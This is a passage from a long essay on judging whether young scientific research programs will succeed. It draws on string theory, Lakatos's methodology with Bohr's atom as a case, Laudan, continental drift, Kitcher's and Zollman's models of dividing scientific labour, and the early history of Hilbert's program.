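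Most physicists found this hard to accept until 1984, when Michael Green and John Schwarz showed that certain inconsistencies that can arise in theories of this type cancel out in string theory. In the 1990s, string theorists found that apparently different versions of the theory were equivalent. Then in 1996 Andrew Strominger and Cumrun Vafa built a model of a black hole in string theory and calculated its entropy by counting the arrangements of its parts. They got the formula that Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking had derived from thermodynamics in the early 1970s. This is close to Pólya's ideal, because the theory could easily have given a different answer and nobody had designed it to give this one.

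None of these results was an experimental test. Caltech's *String theory emerges from almost nothing* reports that a direct test would need a particle collider the size of a galaxy. In the early 2000s, physicists found that the extra dimensions can curl up in at least 10⁵⁰⁰ ways, each giving a universe with different properties. This ended most hopes of identifying the way that describes our universe.

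Two books critical of string theory appeared in 2006, Woit's *Not Even Wrong* and Lee Smolin's *The Trouble with Physics*. Woit argued that string theory makes no testable predictions. Smolin, a former string theorist, called it a dead end and not yet a fully formed theory, according to Publishers Weekly's review of the book. He also described a community prone to groupthink. First Things' *String orthodoxy* quotes his claim that in the United States, theorists who took other approaches to fundamental physics had "almost no career opportunities".

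Smolin's point about jobs matters for the no-alternatives argument because, if few people are looking for alternatives, they may well miss them even when the problem is easy. In the example above, if scientists would miss all nine alternatives 90 percent of the time however hard the problem was, the failed search raises the theory's chance only from 28 to 30 percent. Woit considers the lack of alternatives the best argument for string theory, but adds that people stuck on a hard problem never have an alternative until someone finds one.

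Dawid answered the critics in an interview with Marshall, which Woit quotes in *String theory and post-empiricism*. He said that standards of confirmation are products of science and change with it, so showing that string theorists have departed from an older standard is not enough. He also said that their arguments do rest on observation, because they use facts about how research has gone. Neither reply settles how strong the evidence is. Rovelli (2016), in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation*, argues that relying too heavily on non-empirical confirmation makes science less reliable, and that string theory is a good illustration. In a master's thesis, Nowry (2024) argues that Dawid's reasoning would have supported Henri Poincaré's theory of the ether, which was wrong, equally well. Nowry also suggests that the argument from past success is weaker now because experiments at the Large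 Hadron Collider have not found supersymmetry, a proposed symmetry between types of particle.

More recently, physicists have tried to prove that string theory has no alternatives. They start from general principles and work out which theories satisfy them, a method called bootstrapping. In August 2025, Clifford Cheung, Grant Remmen and two colleagues assumed that collisions never concentrate energy at arbitrarily small distances, added another technical condition, and found that only the string theory formulas fit. Wolchover notes that string theory was already known to have this property of collisions, and Woit called using it "sophistry". In January 2026, Henriette Elvang and two collaborators derived Veneziano's formula from assumptions about ordinary quantum fields. Their main assumption was a very high degree of supersymmetry, which is not seen in nature, and they used an approximation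 that omits rarer versions of each collision.

A proof of this kind is better evidence than a failed search because it does not depend on how clever or numerous the searchers were. But it is only as convincing as its assumptions. Astrid Eichhorn, who works on a rival approach, told Wolchover that space-time may be so far from flat at very short distances that the collisions in these calculations have no meaning. Remmen replied that any complete theory should predict what happens in flat space. Latham Boyle, a physicist at Edinburgh, thinks the results show that string theory is special, but not that it has to be true.

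String theory is still unfinished. *Realism and Ontology in Quantum Mechanics and String Theory* (2025) notes that nobody knows its fundamental equations of motion. Dawid, in *String theory can survive even without empirical evidence*, concedes that physicists were too optimistic in the late 1990s about completing the theory, but maintains that the arguments for its viability look no weaker than they did 25 years ago. He adds that string theorists now often defend their work as worth pursuing rather than as probably right. Even on this friendly account, the signs that impressed physicists in the 1980s and 1990s were a poor guide to how soon the theory would be finished, and we still don't know whether they were good evidence that it is true.

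### Five candidate signals

The arguments of Pólya and Dawid, and the disputes over string theory, suggest five features to look for in a young program. They are hypotheses to test against programs whose outcomes are known.

One sign is a precise aim, because without one researchers cannot tell whether an early result is progress. A precise aim may still be unachievable, and its precision may even help someone prove that it is. String theory has always been weak on precision, since its supporters are still trying to find out exactly what the theory is.

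Solved special cases are more direct evidence if they contain the main difficulty. Researchers naturally begin with the cases they can solve, as Elvang's group did with a highly symmetric model. Pedro Vieira, another physicist Wolchover interviewed, expects what the group learned from it to hold for real particles, but thinks proving this may be impossible because the real equations have too little symmetry to solve.

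When independent methods reach the same answer, the agreement is hard to explain by luck. If two independent methods each have a 10 percent chance of leading to a particular wrong answer, the chance that both do is 1 percent. For methods that share a hidden assumption, that chance may still be close to 10 percent. The black hole calculation is impressive because counting arrangements and applying thermodynamics are such different methods.

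A program with separable steps lets researchers finish and check one part before they have the others. If a program needs four independent results, each with an 80 percent chance of success, achieving two of them raises the program's overall chance from 41 to 64 percent. The finished parts also keep their value if the rest fails. Outsiders have much less evidence for judging a program when none of its parts work until all of them are finished.

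Surprising links are the unexpected explanations in Dawid's third argument. They can explain facts that were already known, such as the black hole formula, so they need not meet the philosopher Imre Lakatos's demand that a program make new predictions. A link is strong evidence only if nobody built the theory to produce it. A forecaster should also ask how many other links researchers looked for and did not find.

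## The track-record view: judge a program by how it handles new problems

String theory produced impressive early results but is still unfinished after more than fifty years. Lakatos would have judged it less by those results than by how its researchers responded to difficulties. Lakatos (1978) points out in *The methodology of scientific research programmes* that every program has difficulties. When Newton published his theory of gravitation, astronomers already knew that it could not properly explain the motion of the moon. If scientists had to drop any theory that conflicted with an observation, they would have dropped Newton's at once.

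### Core, belt and heuristic

In Lakatos's account, a program has a hard core, a few claims that its members agree not to give up. For Newton's followers, these were the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. A protective belt of other assumptions surrounds the core, such as how the atmosphere bends light or how many planets there are. Predictions follow from the core and the belt together, so a failed prediction shows only that some assumption in one or the other is false. The program's members look for the error in the belt. If a planet strayed from its calculated path, a Newtonian could suppose that an unknown planet was pulling on it and work out where that planet must be.

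People can protect any theory this way indefinitely, so Lakatos judges a program by what the repairs lead to. A program is progressive if its members keep predicting unexpected facts as they revise the belt, and observations confirm some of those predictions. It is degenerating if its members only explain facts after someone has found them by chance or predicted them from a rival program.

Lakatos calls a repair ad hoc if it yields no new predictions or if none of its new predictions is confirmed. He also calls a successful repair ad hoc if it is unrelated to the program's positive heuristic, a partly worked-out plan for improving the theory. Newton, for example, began with a single point-like planet and a fixed sun. He then let both bodies move around their common centre of gravity, added more planets, gave the bodies size, and finally let the planets attract one another. He knew that the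 early versions were false and knew roughly what would replace them, so their failures were no reason to stop.

To apply the standard, a researcher would list every revision of the theory over some period and record which new predictions each one led to, whether anyone confirmed them, and whether the revision followed the plan. This method gives no answer until researchers have revised the theory several times and experimenters have had time to test the predictions.

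### Bohr's atom

One of Lakatos's main examples is the theory of the atom that Niels Bohr published in 1913. Ernest Rutherford had pictured the atom as a tiny planetary system, with electrons orbiting a nucleus. By the accepted theory of electromagnetism, such an atom should collapse. Bohr set the conflict aside and assumed that electrons have certain stable orbits, and that an atom gives off light only when an electron jumps from one orbit to another. For hydrogen, the possible wavelengths λ are then given by

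1/λ = R(1/a² − 1/b²)

where R is a constant and a and b are whole numbers that label the lower and the higher orbit. Spectroscopists already knew the lines with a = 2 and a = 3. The formula also implied lines with a = 1, 4 and 5, and by Lakatos's dates experimenters found these in 1914, 1922 and 1924.

Other lines seemed to refute the theory. Edward Pickering had discovered them in the light of a star in 1896, and Alfred Fowler later produced them in a tube of hydrogen and helium. They fitted the formula for a = 2 only if b could be 2.5, 3.5 and so on, which Bohr's model forbids. Bohr replied that they came from helium that had lost one of its two electrons. Doubling the charge of the nucleus makes the energies four times as large, and

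4R(1/4² − 1/b²) = R(1/2² − 1/(b/2)²)

so an odd b produces exactly the half-numbers that had looked impossible. Bohr predicted that the lines would appear in a mixture of helium and chlorine, and they did.

Fowler then objected that the measured wavelengths differed slightly from those Bohr had predicted. Bohr answered that he had treated the nucleus as fixed, whereas it and the electron circle their common centre of gravity. To correct for this, he replaced the electron's mass m with m/(1 + m/M), where M is the mass of the nucleus. Helium's nucleus is about four times as heavy as hydrogen's, so its correction is smaller, and the factor of 4 becomes about 4.0016. Fowler conceded the point. Bohr had planned from the start to drop the fixed nucleus and to include elliptical orbits. Arnold Sommerfeld worked out the elliptical orbits in 1915, added corrections from relativity, and explained why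 some hydrogen lines are double.

By the mid-1920s, physicists were instead repairing Bohr's program with rules chosen to fit particular data. When measurements contradicted Bohr's formula for the light from two-atom molecules, they replaced its m² term, where m is a whole number, with m(m + 1). In 1924 Alfred Landé introduced another such rule to account for double lines in the spectra of alkali metals. That same year Louis de Broglie published the first version of wave mechanics, which soon replaced Bohr's program.

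The program therefore progressed for about a decade, and a physicist who joined in 1914 because of its record would have chosen well. But the decline was slow to show in the record. One of the series of hydrogen lines that Bohr had predicted was not observed until 1924, when the program was already degenerating. A forecaster should therefore date a success by when researchers made the prediction, because confirmations can keep arriving after the new ideas have run out.

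Lakatos's history also needs to be read with care. He called his case studies rational reconstructions and warned that some statements in the one on Bohr should be taken with "tons" of salt. He included electron spin in Bohr's original plan, although Bohr accepted the idea only in 1926. Lakatos defended this by arguing that spin fitted the plan naturally. For a forecaster, this is hindsight bias, because it makes the 1913 plan look more complete than it was.

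### How long to wait

Another of Lakatos's cases shows how long a program can look hopeless and still recover. In 1815 William Prout claimed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. Many measured weights were not, and his followers blamed impure samples. They overturned one accepted method of purification after another, but some elements still did not fit, and in 1860 the chemist Jean Stas concluded that the hypothesis had no foundation. About fifty years later, Rutherford's school realised that a chemically pure element can be a mixture of atoms with different weights, and that chemists had been measuring averages. Prout's idea became central to the theory of the atom. The explanation came from a distant program in physics, so a forecaster in 1860 could not have found any sign of it in the record of Prout's followers.

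Paul Feyerabend (1970), in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, argued that cases like this make Lakatos's standard empty. What looks like degeneration may be the start of a much longer advance, so the standard has practical force only with a time limit. Without one, he wrote, it is a "verbal ornament". But any limit invites the question, "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?"

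Lakatos replied that Feyerabend had confused judging a program with telling people what to do. Scientists may rationally take the risk of staying with a degenerating program, even after a rival has overtaken it, as long as they don't deceive themselves about the risk. Each side's score must therefore be public. This is a good answer for the individual scientist. But Lakatos added that journals should generally refuse papers from people who stick to a degenerating program, and that foundations should refuse them money. An editor or funder who follows this advice still has to decide when a program has degenerated far enough to be refused, which is the problem Feyerabend raised.

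A forecaster can avoid the question by treating the score as evidence about probability. Suppose researchers in a sound program get a confirmed new prediction from 60 percent of their revisions, and those in an unsound program from 20 percent. A forecaster who starts at even odds and sees three revisions without a success should lower the chance that the program is sound to 11 percent. One success after that raises it to 27 percent. This method sets no fixed limit, and a late recovery counts in the program's favour. When to stop depends on what another year of work would cost and what else the same people could do.

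However, nobody has measured the two percentages, and Lakatos did not claim to know them. He wrote that the growth of a program cannot be predicted. He also admitted that his rules need a further principle of induction to connect a good score with getting closer to the truth. A forecaster similarly has to assume that programs that have progressed tend to keep progressing, and Bohr's program shows that this assumption can fail within a few years.

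Deciding what counts as new is also difficult. The Balmer formula for hydrogen's spectral lines was well known before Bohr derived it, but Lakatos argues that Bohr's version was a new fact because it concerned the energies of orbits rather than spectral lines. He accepts that people often recognise such novelty only long afterwards. Two scorers could therefore give the same young program different marks, at the stage when a funder most needs the answer.

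### Earlier answers: Urbach and Laudan

In a 1978 essay, *The Objective Promise of a Research Programme*, the philosopher Peter Urbach argued that a program is more promising the further its heuristic, or plan for solving problems, dictates the next steps. For each problem the program now faces, a researcher would check whether the plan specifies which assumption to change and how, or leaves this to somebody's ingenuity. Researchers can do this as soon as the plan is in writing, before anyone has tested a prediction. Bohr's program would have scored well in 1913, at least for hydrogen.

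A detailed plan gives researchers something to do, but it may direct them to the wrong work. Prout's followers had clear instructions to purify their samples further and weigh them again. Chemical purification could not have succeeded, because the different atoms of an element behave alike in chemical reactions. Lakatos thought that Marxists had a sketch of how to deal with awkward facts but always filled it in after the event. This example is less independent than it seems, because he wanted a standard that would exclude Soviet Marxism from science, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016). Urbach's measure also penalises a program whose founders are still looking for basic concepts, since they can't yet write down the later steps.

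Larry Laudan proposed a different measure in his 1977 book *Progress and Its Problems*. He distinguished accepting a research tradition, his term for something like a program, from pursuing it. To decide which tradition to accept, scientists should count the problems each has solved, giving more weight to important ones, and subtract the anomalies and conceptual difficulties that remain. They should decide which to pursue by comparing how fast these totals are rising. According to *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality* (von Eckardt, 1990), Laudan's rule is that pursuing a tradition is rational if its rate of progress is higher than any rival's.

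Suppose an old tradition has a total of 100 and gains 1 a year, while a new one has a total of 5 and gains 3 a year. Scientists should accept the old tradition and pursue the new one. If both rates held, the new tradition would catch up after about 48 years.

A young tradition's early rate of solving problems is likely to overstate its later rate, because researchers tend to solve the easy problems first. The early rate is also unreliable when it rests on only a few solutions. If solutions arrive at random and a tradition has produced three so far, its underlying rate could plausibly be anything from a fifth of the observed rate to three times as high. The rule of choosing the fastest tradition therefore requires at least several years of results, and rivals working on comparable problems. Even then, the fastest tradition may be very unlikely to reach its aim. If everyone followed the rule,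 nobody would work on the second fastest, a drawback that models of dividing scientific labour try to address.

Von Eckardt criticised the rule with particular attention to cognitive science, at a time when scholars were arguing over whether it was rational to pursue that field. Laudan (1981) had already answered other critics in *Philosophy of Progress*, complaining that they asked whether science ought to be as he described it, whereas his main concern was whether it is. A forecaster has a third question, which is whether the traditions that once had the highest rates of progress went on to succeed. A study of how scientists choose what to work on would not answer it, because they may all be following a poor guide to success.

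### Continental drift as a test

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that today's continents are fragments of a single land mass. NASA Earth Observatory's *Alfred Wegener (1880-1930)* describes geologists' reaction as "militantly hostile" and says that most of the fiercest attacks were on Wegener himself, as an outsider. According to Frankel's *The Continental Drift Controversy*, the debate lasted sixty years and ended with the acceptance of plate tectonics.

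Lakatos's standard would have given Wegener's theory a low score in 1930, because geologists already knew most of his evidence, such as the matching coastlines and fossils on either side of the Atlantic. Laudan's rule would have given no clear answer, because geologists disagreed about whether Wegener had solved the problems these facts posed or only replaced them with a worse one, namely what force could move a continent.

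The philosopher Dunja Šešelja and her co-authors have proposed criteria of pursuit-worthiness for this early stage. A researcher would check whether the theory explains facts that matter to the field, whether many inferences connect its parts, whether its supporters have a way of working on its known inconsistencies, and whether they are still developing it. The researcher can judge most of this within a few years of the first publication, without waiting for a confirmed prediction. Šešelja and Erik Weber applied such criteria to continental drift in 2012 and concluded that it was worth pursuing in the first half of the twentieth century. On their account, geologists who rejected it as unworthy of further work were irrational, even if they had good reason not to accept it yet.

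Scholars still disagree about why geologists resisted continental drift for so long. On the usual account, they lacked evidence until Harry Hess supplied it decades later. Pellegrini (2019), in *Styles of Thought on the Continental Drift Debate*, rejects this as too neat, arguing that evidence is always ambiguous and that controversies end partly through social agreement among experts. Weber and Šešelja replied in 2020 that the usual account is a form of what they called "crude empiricism", and that other explanations of the debate as rational survive his criticism. If Pellegrini is right, Lakatos's public score is less objective than it looks, since the experts who keep it have a stake in the result.

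Drift is a lenient test of the criteria. Šešelja and Weber already knew the outcome, and criteria loose enough to approve of every new idea would have approved of this one. The success is also partial, since Fano and Macchia point out in *Robustness and The Rejection of Wegener's Continental Drift in the Thirties* that plate tectonics is quite different from Wegener's original theory. A harder test would apply the same criteria to failed geological theories, such as the idea that the continents separated because the Earth was expanding, and see whether they scored lower.

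## The view that success cannot be foreseen, so effort should be spread

Most geologists rejected Wegener's theory of continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, but a few, notably Alexander du Toit, kept working on it. The philosopher Kitcher (1990) argues in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* that geology was better off for this, even if du Toit's own choice was irrational. Nobody had to foresee that drift would succeed, as long as someone kept developing it. The most sceptical forecasters want to get this benefit deliberately by dividing researchers among several programs instead of trying to pick the winner.

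### Why foresight might be impossible

The philosopher Karl Popper thought he could prove that some foresight is impossible. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he attacked the belief that history follows laws that let people predict its course. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how knowledge will grow, so nobody can predict history. *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes his claim that predicting history is impossible "for strictly logical reasons". People usually defend the premise that the growth of knowledge is unpredictable by arguing that anyone who could work out today what scientists will discover tomorrow would already have made the discovery.

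Popper's argument does rule out predicting the content of a discovery. Hilbert could not have described a proof of the Riemann hypothesis without having one. But he could estimate the chance that somebody would find a proof without knowing any of its steps. The argument only limits how confident he could be that one would be found. Since false statements have no proofs, someone who thinks there is a 70 percent chance that a proof will be found must think the hypothesis has at least a 70 percent chance of being true. To be certain that a proof was coming, Hilbert would have had to know already that the hypothesis was true.

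The argument is stronger against forecasts about young programs. A forecaster can give a probability only to an outcome that somebody can describe, and a program looking for new basic concepts may succeed in a way that nobody can describe yet. Discoveries also change the tools that researchers use, as AI did for mathematicians in 2026, so a method that nobody has thought of yet may make a forecast a bad one.

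Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, had a different reason for doubt. He held that scientists rely on tacit knowledge, which they cannot put into words. He did not deny that they have foresight. *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge* treats "the knowledge of approaching discovery" as the model case of scientific knowledge, and describes it as personal and usually solitary. Nobody else can collect this knowledge, so *The Republic of Science* (Polanyi, 1962) compares science to a market, in which people coordinate by adjusting to one another's results without direction from a central authority.

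However, a scientist who cannot explain a hunch can still estimate the probability that it is right. Other people can then score that estimate against the outcome or combine it with estimates from other scientists. Polanyi's argument also doesn't establish how often the sense of an approaching discovery is right. Hilbert seems to have had that sense about a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is still unproven.

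The historian of science Thomas Kuhn thought disagreement among scientists was useful. In a 1977 essay he listed five values by which they judge theories: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fertility. Scientists share these values but weigh them differently, so while a theory is unsettled some will back it and others will not. If they all followed one rule, they would change sides at once, leaving nobody to develop the alternative. The instructor's notes in the University of Pittsburgh's *HPS 2501/Phil 2600 Philosophy of Science Fall 2011* (2011) call the essay "deeply flawed" and raise the common complaint that Kuhn gives theory choice no basis in fact. Even if that complaint is unfair, differences in how scientists weigh the values might put far too many or far too few of them on one theory.

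### How many people on each method

Kitcher, who credits Kuhn with posing the problem, asked what the right numbers would be. Suppose that N chemists want to find the structure of a molecule and can choose between two methods. If n of them use a method, its chance of success is

p(1 − e^(−kn))

where p is the chance the method would have with unlimited workers, and k reflects how quickly extra workers bring the chance up towards p. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the two methods cannot both succeed, so the community's chance of success is the sum of the two.

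Let there be 100 chemists, with p₁ = 0.6 for the first method, p₂ = 0.3 for the second, and k = 0.05 for both. If everyone joins the likelier method, the chance of success is 60 percent. But the hundredth person adds only about 0.02 percentage points to it, and would add 1.5 points as the first person on the other method. It pays to keep moving people until one more move would gain nothing, which happens when

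p₁e^(−kn) = p₂e^(−k(N − n))

Taking logarithms gives Kitcher's formula for the number who should use the likelier method:

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂)/2k

In the example n is 57, which leaves 43 people for the less likely method, and the chance of success rises to 83 percent.

The size of this gain depends heavily on the assumption that only one method can succeed. If the methods succeed or fail independently, the best split is about 62 to 38 and raises the chance of success only from 60 to 68 percent. If the aim is unachievable, every method fails and no division of labour helps.

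Sometimes everyone should use the same method. With only ten chemists, kN is 0.5, which is less than ln p₁ − ln p₂ (about 0.69), so all ten should use the likelier method. Kitcher also considers methods that make little progress until a critical mass of people has joined. In his example, if each method needs all 100 chemists to reach its full promise, an even split gives a 45 percent chance of success, compared with 60 percent if everyone joins the likelier one. A foundational program that needs many people to build its basic tools may resemble this case more than the first example.

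### Credit for being first

If each chemist chooses the method more likely to succeed, they will all choose the same one. Kitcher suggests that selfish chemists would do better as a group. Suppose they care only about winning a prize for finding the structure, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. When all 100 use the likelier method, each has a 0.6 percent chance of winning, but someone who switches to the other method, which no one is using, has a 1.5 percent chance. People keep switching until 72 are using one method and 28 the other. The community's chance of success is then 81 percent, almost as high as with the best split.

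Effort may fail to spread to a program that needs a critical mass of researchers, because one person who switches alone achieves almost nothing and so has no reason to switch. Kitcher's solution is for a laboratory director to move a whole team at once.

The priority rule, which gives the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, is roughly a reward of this kind. Strevens (2003) argues in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* that the rule suits science because a second discovery of the same thing brings society little additional benefit. Rewarding scientists for effort or talent would give them no reason to leave a crowded program. Rubin and Schneider (2021) explain in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* that, in Strevens's model, scientists under the priority rule weigh a program's chance of success against the credit they could expect from it. More of them join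 the promising programs, but not all do.

In practice, Rubin and Schneider point out, credit depends on whom other scientists happen to associate with a discovery. James Sakoda invented a computational model of segregation before Thomas Schelling, but people call it the Schelling model. In Rubin and Schneider's simulations, prestige can accumulate with people who are already well placed in the community, and this can move the division of labour away from the optimum. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, objects that the case for the priority rule assumes that published findings are reliable, while the rule itself discourages anyone from checking them. Strevens (2013), in *Herding and the quest for credit*, also examines how the rule can fail, including several ways in which one program could end up with far too many people.

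Scientists also need to know what their colleagues are doing. In *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) simulated 500 scientists choosing between two projects with the same payoff and the same maximum chance of success, the harder of which needed more people. They rewarded each scientist for how much they added to a project's chance of success. When everyone could see what everyone else was working on, most chose the harder project, which was the best arrangement for a community of that size. They then placed the scientists on a map where the greatest possible distance was about 24 units and let each see only nearby colleagues. When scientists could see up to 12 units away, most chose the easier project. When they could see less than 7 units away, nobody worked on the harder one.

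### When less communication helps

Kitcher's chemists spread out because they want prizes. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, Zollman looked for a way to keep several options under study when people always work on whatever they think best. He imagines four medical researchers who put the chance that a new treatment beats the old one at 33, 49, 51 and 66 percent. The two who favour the new treatment test it. It is better, but both get mildly discouraging results, each of which had a 40 percent chance of occurring if the treatment is better and 60 percent if it is worse. The chance of both tests going this way is 16 percent. When all four researchers share the results, even the most optimistic one's estimate falls to 46 percent. Everyone returns to the old treatment, which reveals nothing about the new one, so they never discover their mistake. If the optimist had seen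 only her own result, her estimate would have been 56 percent and she would have run another test.

Zollman then simulated groups of up to about ten people with random starting beliefs. In each round, everyone used the option they thought better and updated their beliefs by Bayes' rule on their own results and those of the people they were linked to. He compared a ring, in which each person hears from two neighbours, a wheel, which is a ring with one member linked to everybody, and a complete network, in which everyone hears from everyone. Over 10,000 runs for each size, the ring settled on the better option most often and the complete network least often, but the ring was by far the slowest. Well-connected groups spread both misleading results and good evidence quickly, so they settle faster but are wrong more often. Zollman found the same trade-off across all possible networks of six people.

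This can be reconciled with Muldoon and Weisberg's finding that less information made things worse, because their scientists did not know what others were working on, while Zollman's do not know what others have found. A community could publish who is working on what and still be slow to circulate early results. Zollman's result also conflicts with Polanyi, who argued in *The Republic of Science* that scientists cut off from one another's results would soon run out of worthwhile problems. Zollman's model omits this effect because its two options are fixed at the start and no result can suggest a third.

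The effect is also fragile. Zollman set the two options' success rates at 0.5 and 0.501, with each person making 1,000 trials per round. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) repeated the simulations with other values in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* For ten people, raising the better option's rate to 0.51 cut the ring's advantage to less than two percentage points, and at 0.525 the advantage disappeared. Larger groups gained little from the ring even at Zollman's original rates. With 100 people, the ring found the better option in every run and the complete network in 99.12 percent of runs, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average and the complete network took 20. Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that limiting communication helps only when learning is especially hard, with few researchers, small batches of data and nearly equal options.

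Foundational programs may well be hard in this sense, since they often have few members and go years between informative results. But the models assume that each attempt succeeds or fails at a fixed, measurable rate, which is hardly true of a search for basic concepts. Rosenstock and colleagues say that nobody has a good sense of which real communities the models represent. They also see better ways to avoid giving up too early. Some people can keep exploring an option that looks worse, or the community can demand more data before dropping an option. Neither approach requires ignoring good evidence.

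The broader finding that it helps to keep several options open for a while is more robust. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, reviews later models and laboratory experiments and reports that diversity helps groups with hard problems but matters little for easy ones. He adds that preserving diversity slows agreement, and that some ways of preserving it tend to polarise the community. Exploring an unpopular option benefits everyone, but the burden falls on the person who does it, so individuals left to themselves may do too little of it.

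### Dividing effort still takes judgement

Kitcher's formula uses p₁ and p₂, the two methods' probabilities of success, which a thorough sceptic says nobody can know. Kitcher anticipated this objection, and regards exact probabilities as an idealisation of rough judgements scientists already make, such as that too many people are working on a method. Muldoon and Weisberg, however, report that scientists also divide themselves poorly among projects when they do not all know the projects' true chances of success.

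In the example with 100 chemists, a planner who had no idea which method was more likely to work would put 50 people on each. The chance of success would still be 83 percent, less than half a percentage point below the best possible. This suggests that planners need enough judgement to shortlist two good methods, but it hardly matters whether they can rank them.

Drawing up the shortlist is harder. Suppose the planner also lists three worthless methods and cannot tell them from the others. Dividing people evenly puts 20 on each of the five methods, and the chance of success falls to 57 percent, slightly lower than if everyone had worked on the method most likely to succeed. With eighteen worthless methods, it falls to 20 percent. A funder who spreads effort does not need to make fine comparisons, but still needs to judge tractability well enough to leave out most of the hopeless methods.

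Spreading effort makes more sense when each attempt takes less work. If better tools made each chemist twenty times as productive, dividing the chemists evenly among all twenty methods would succeed 89 percent of the time, even if no one knew which two methods were any good. OpenAI was in a similar position when it tried its model on thousands of mathematical problems. People who must commit years of their own work to a single program are much closer to the position of the chemists without those tools.

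## Do precise aims and early partial results predict success? Hilbert's program

In 1928, Hilbert's program would have looked promising. Its aims were unusually precise, its members had already solved several special cases, and they could finish one part without waiting for the others. Within three years, Kurt Gödel had proved two theorems that led most logicians to give up the program's central aim. The program is therefore a hard test for the structural view, which holds that such signs help predict success.

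### What Hilbert wanted to prove

Hilbert was responding to contradictions in set theory. In ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so a single one makes a system useless. If every property determines a set, then there is a set of all sets that are not members of themselves, and that set is a member of itself exactly when it is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rise and Fall of the Entscheidungsproblem* quotes Hilbert's remark that the discovery of this contradiction had "a downright catastrophic effect" in mathematics.

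Mathematicians usually showed that a theory was consistent, or free of contradiction, by interpreting it in another theory. If points in the plane are interpreted as pairs of real numbers, for example, then a contradiction in geometry would produce one in the theory of real numbers. This only moved the problem to the other theory, so in 1900 Hilbert asked for a direct proof that the axioms of arithmetic are consistent. In *Hilbert's Program Then and Now*, Zach traces how that request grew into the program Hilbert presented in Hamburg in 1921.

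The first step was to formalize mathematics, which means writing its statements in an artificial language and its proofs as strings of symbols that follow fixed rules. Someone can then check each line of a proof without knowing what the symbols mean. For example, let 0′ stand for 1, 0″ for 2 and so on, and take two axioms for addition: t + 0 = t and t + s′ = (t + s)′. To derive 2 + 1 = 3, start with 0″ + 0′. The second axiom turns it into (0″ + 0)′, and the first turns that into 0‴, which stands for 3.

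The second step was to prove that no such derivation ends in a contradiction, such as 0 = 0′. Hilbert wanted the proof to use only what he called finitary reasoning, which deals with finite objects that people can survey completely. He gave examples of it but never an exact definition. Anyone can see, for instance, that two strokes followed by three make the same row as three followed by two. For a given p, the claim that there is a prime between p + 1 and p! + 1 is also finitary, because it is shorthand for a finite list of cases. The claim that some number, with no limit on its size, has a certain property is not finitary, because nobody can check every number.

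Hilbert also hoped for completeness and a decision procedure. A system is complete if, for every statement in its language, the axioms prove either the statement or its negation. A decision procedure is a mechanical method that determines in finitely many steps whether the axioms prove a given formula. Truth tables do this for the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". The formula "if A and B, then A" is true for all four combinations of truth and falsity for A and B, so it is provable. A consistent system that is complete also has a decision procedure, because anyone can list all derivations in order of length until one ends in the statement or its negation.

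### Why success looked close

Hilbert planned to prove consistency by removing the infinite from derivations. He replaced "there is an x with property A" with a term, εₓA(x), that stands for a number with the property if there is one. Under a new axiom, if a number t has the property, so does εₓA(x).

Zach (2026), in *Hilbert's Program and Infinity*, considers a derivation that contains only one such term. For example, suppose the derivation ends in 0 = 0′ and A(x) is x × x = 9. The method first replaces the term with 0 everywhere. One of the axioms may then read "if 3 × 3 = 9, then 0 × 0 = 9", which is false. But 3 does have the property, so a search through 1, 2 and 3 will find the smallest number that has it. Replacing the term with that number instead turns every axiom into a true statement about particular numbers. The rules of logic lead only from truths to truths, so the derivation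 cannot end in 0 = 0′.

Most derivations contain many of these terms, often nested inside one another. Changing one value can make an axiom about another term false, and the procedure then has to revise earlier choices. Hilbert's group needed to prove that the procedure always stops. Kripke (2021), in *The Collapse of the Hilbert Program*, argues that the group was sure it would stop because they privately believed the axioms of arithmetic were true. If the axioms are true, correct values for all the terms exist, and finding them seemed to the group like a technical matter.

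The published results seemed to support this. Wilhelm Ackermann's 1924 dissertation offered a consistency proof for a version of analysis, the theory of the real numbers. John von Neumann completed a proof for a related system in 1925 and published it in 1927. Ackermann then devised a new version of his proof for arithmetic, which Hilbert's assistant Paul Bernays checked and believed was correct. At a congress in Bologna in 1928, Hilbert said that Ackermann and von Neumann had established the consistency of number theory. He said that all that remained for analysis was to prove "an elementary finiteness theorem that is purely arithmetical".

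Work on the other two aims was also going well. Bernays had proved in 1918 that the axioms for "and", "or", "not" and "if" are complete. Leopold Löwenheim had found a decision procedure for formulas whose predicates apply to one thing at a time, such as "x is even" but not "x is less than y". During the 1920s, Bernays, Ackermann, Moses Schönfinkel, Frank Ramsey and others found procedures for further classes of formulas. In 1929 Gödel proved that the axioms of first-order logic, the logic of "all" and "some" applied to individual things, are enough to derive every formula that is true under all interpretations.

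The same year, Mojżesz Presburger, a student of Alfred Tarski in Warsaw, proved that arithmetic with addition but no multiplication is complete and has a decision procedure. His method eliminates "there is" and "every" one at a time. For example, "there is an x such that x + x = y" becomes "y is even", which doesn't mention x. Deciding whether every y is either even or one more than an even number then only requires checking the two possible remainders when y is divided by 2. The method also reduces every other statement in this language to a finite calculation.

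### Warnings before 1930

In 1906, Henri Poincaré objected that a consistency proof Hilbert had sketched in a lecture was circular. The sketch relied on induction (if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it), which is one of the principles that a consistency proof for arithmetic has to justify. Hilbert later held that the proof needs only a weak, finitary kind of induction about strings of symbols, whereas the induction axiom covers every property that the formal language can express. This answers the objection if the weak kind is enough. It turned out not to be, and the program failed for that reason, but Poincaré had not shown this.

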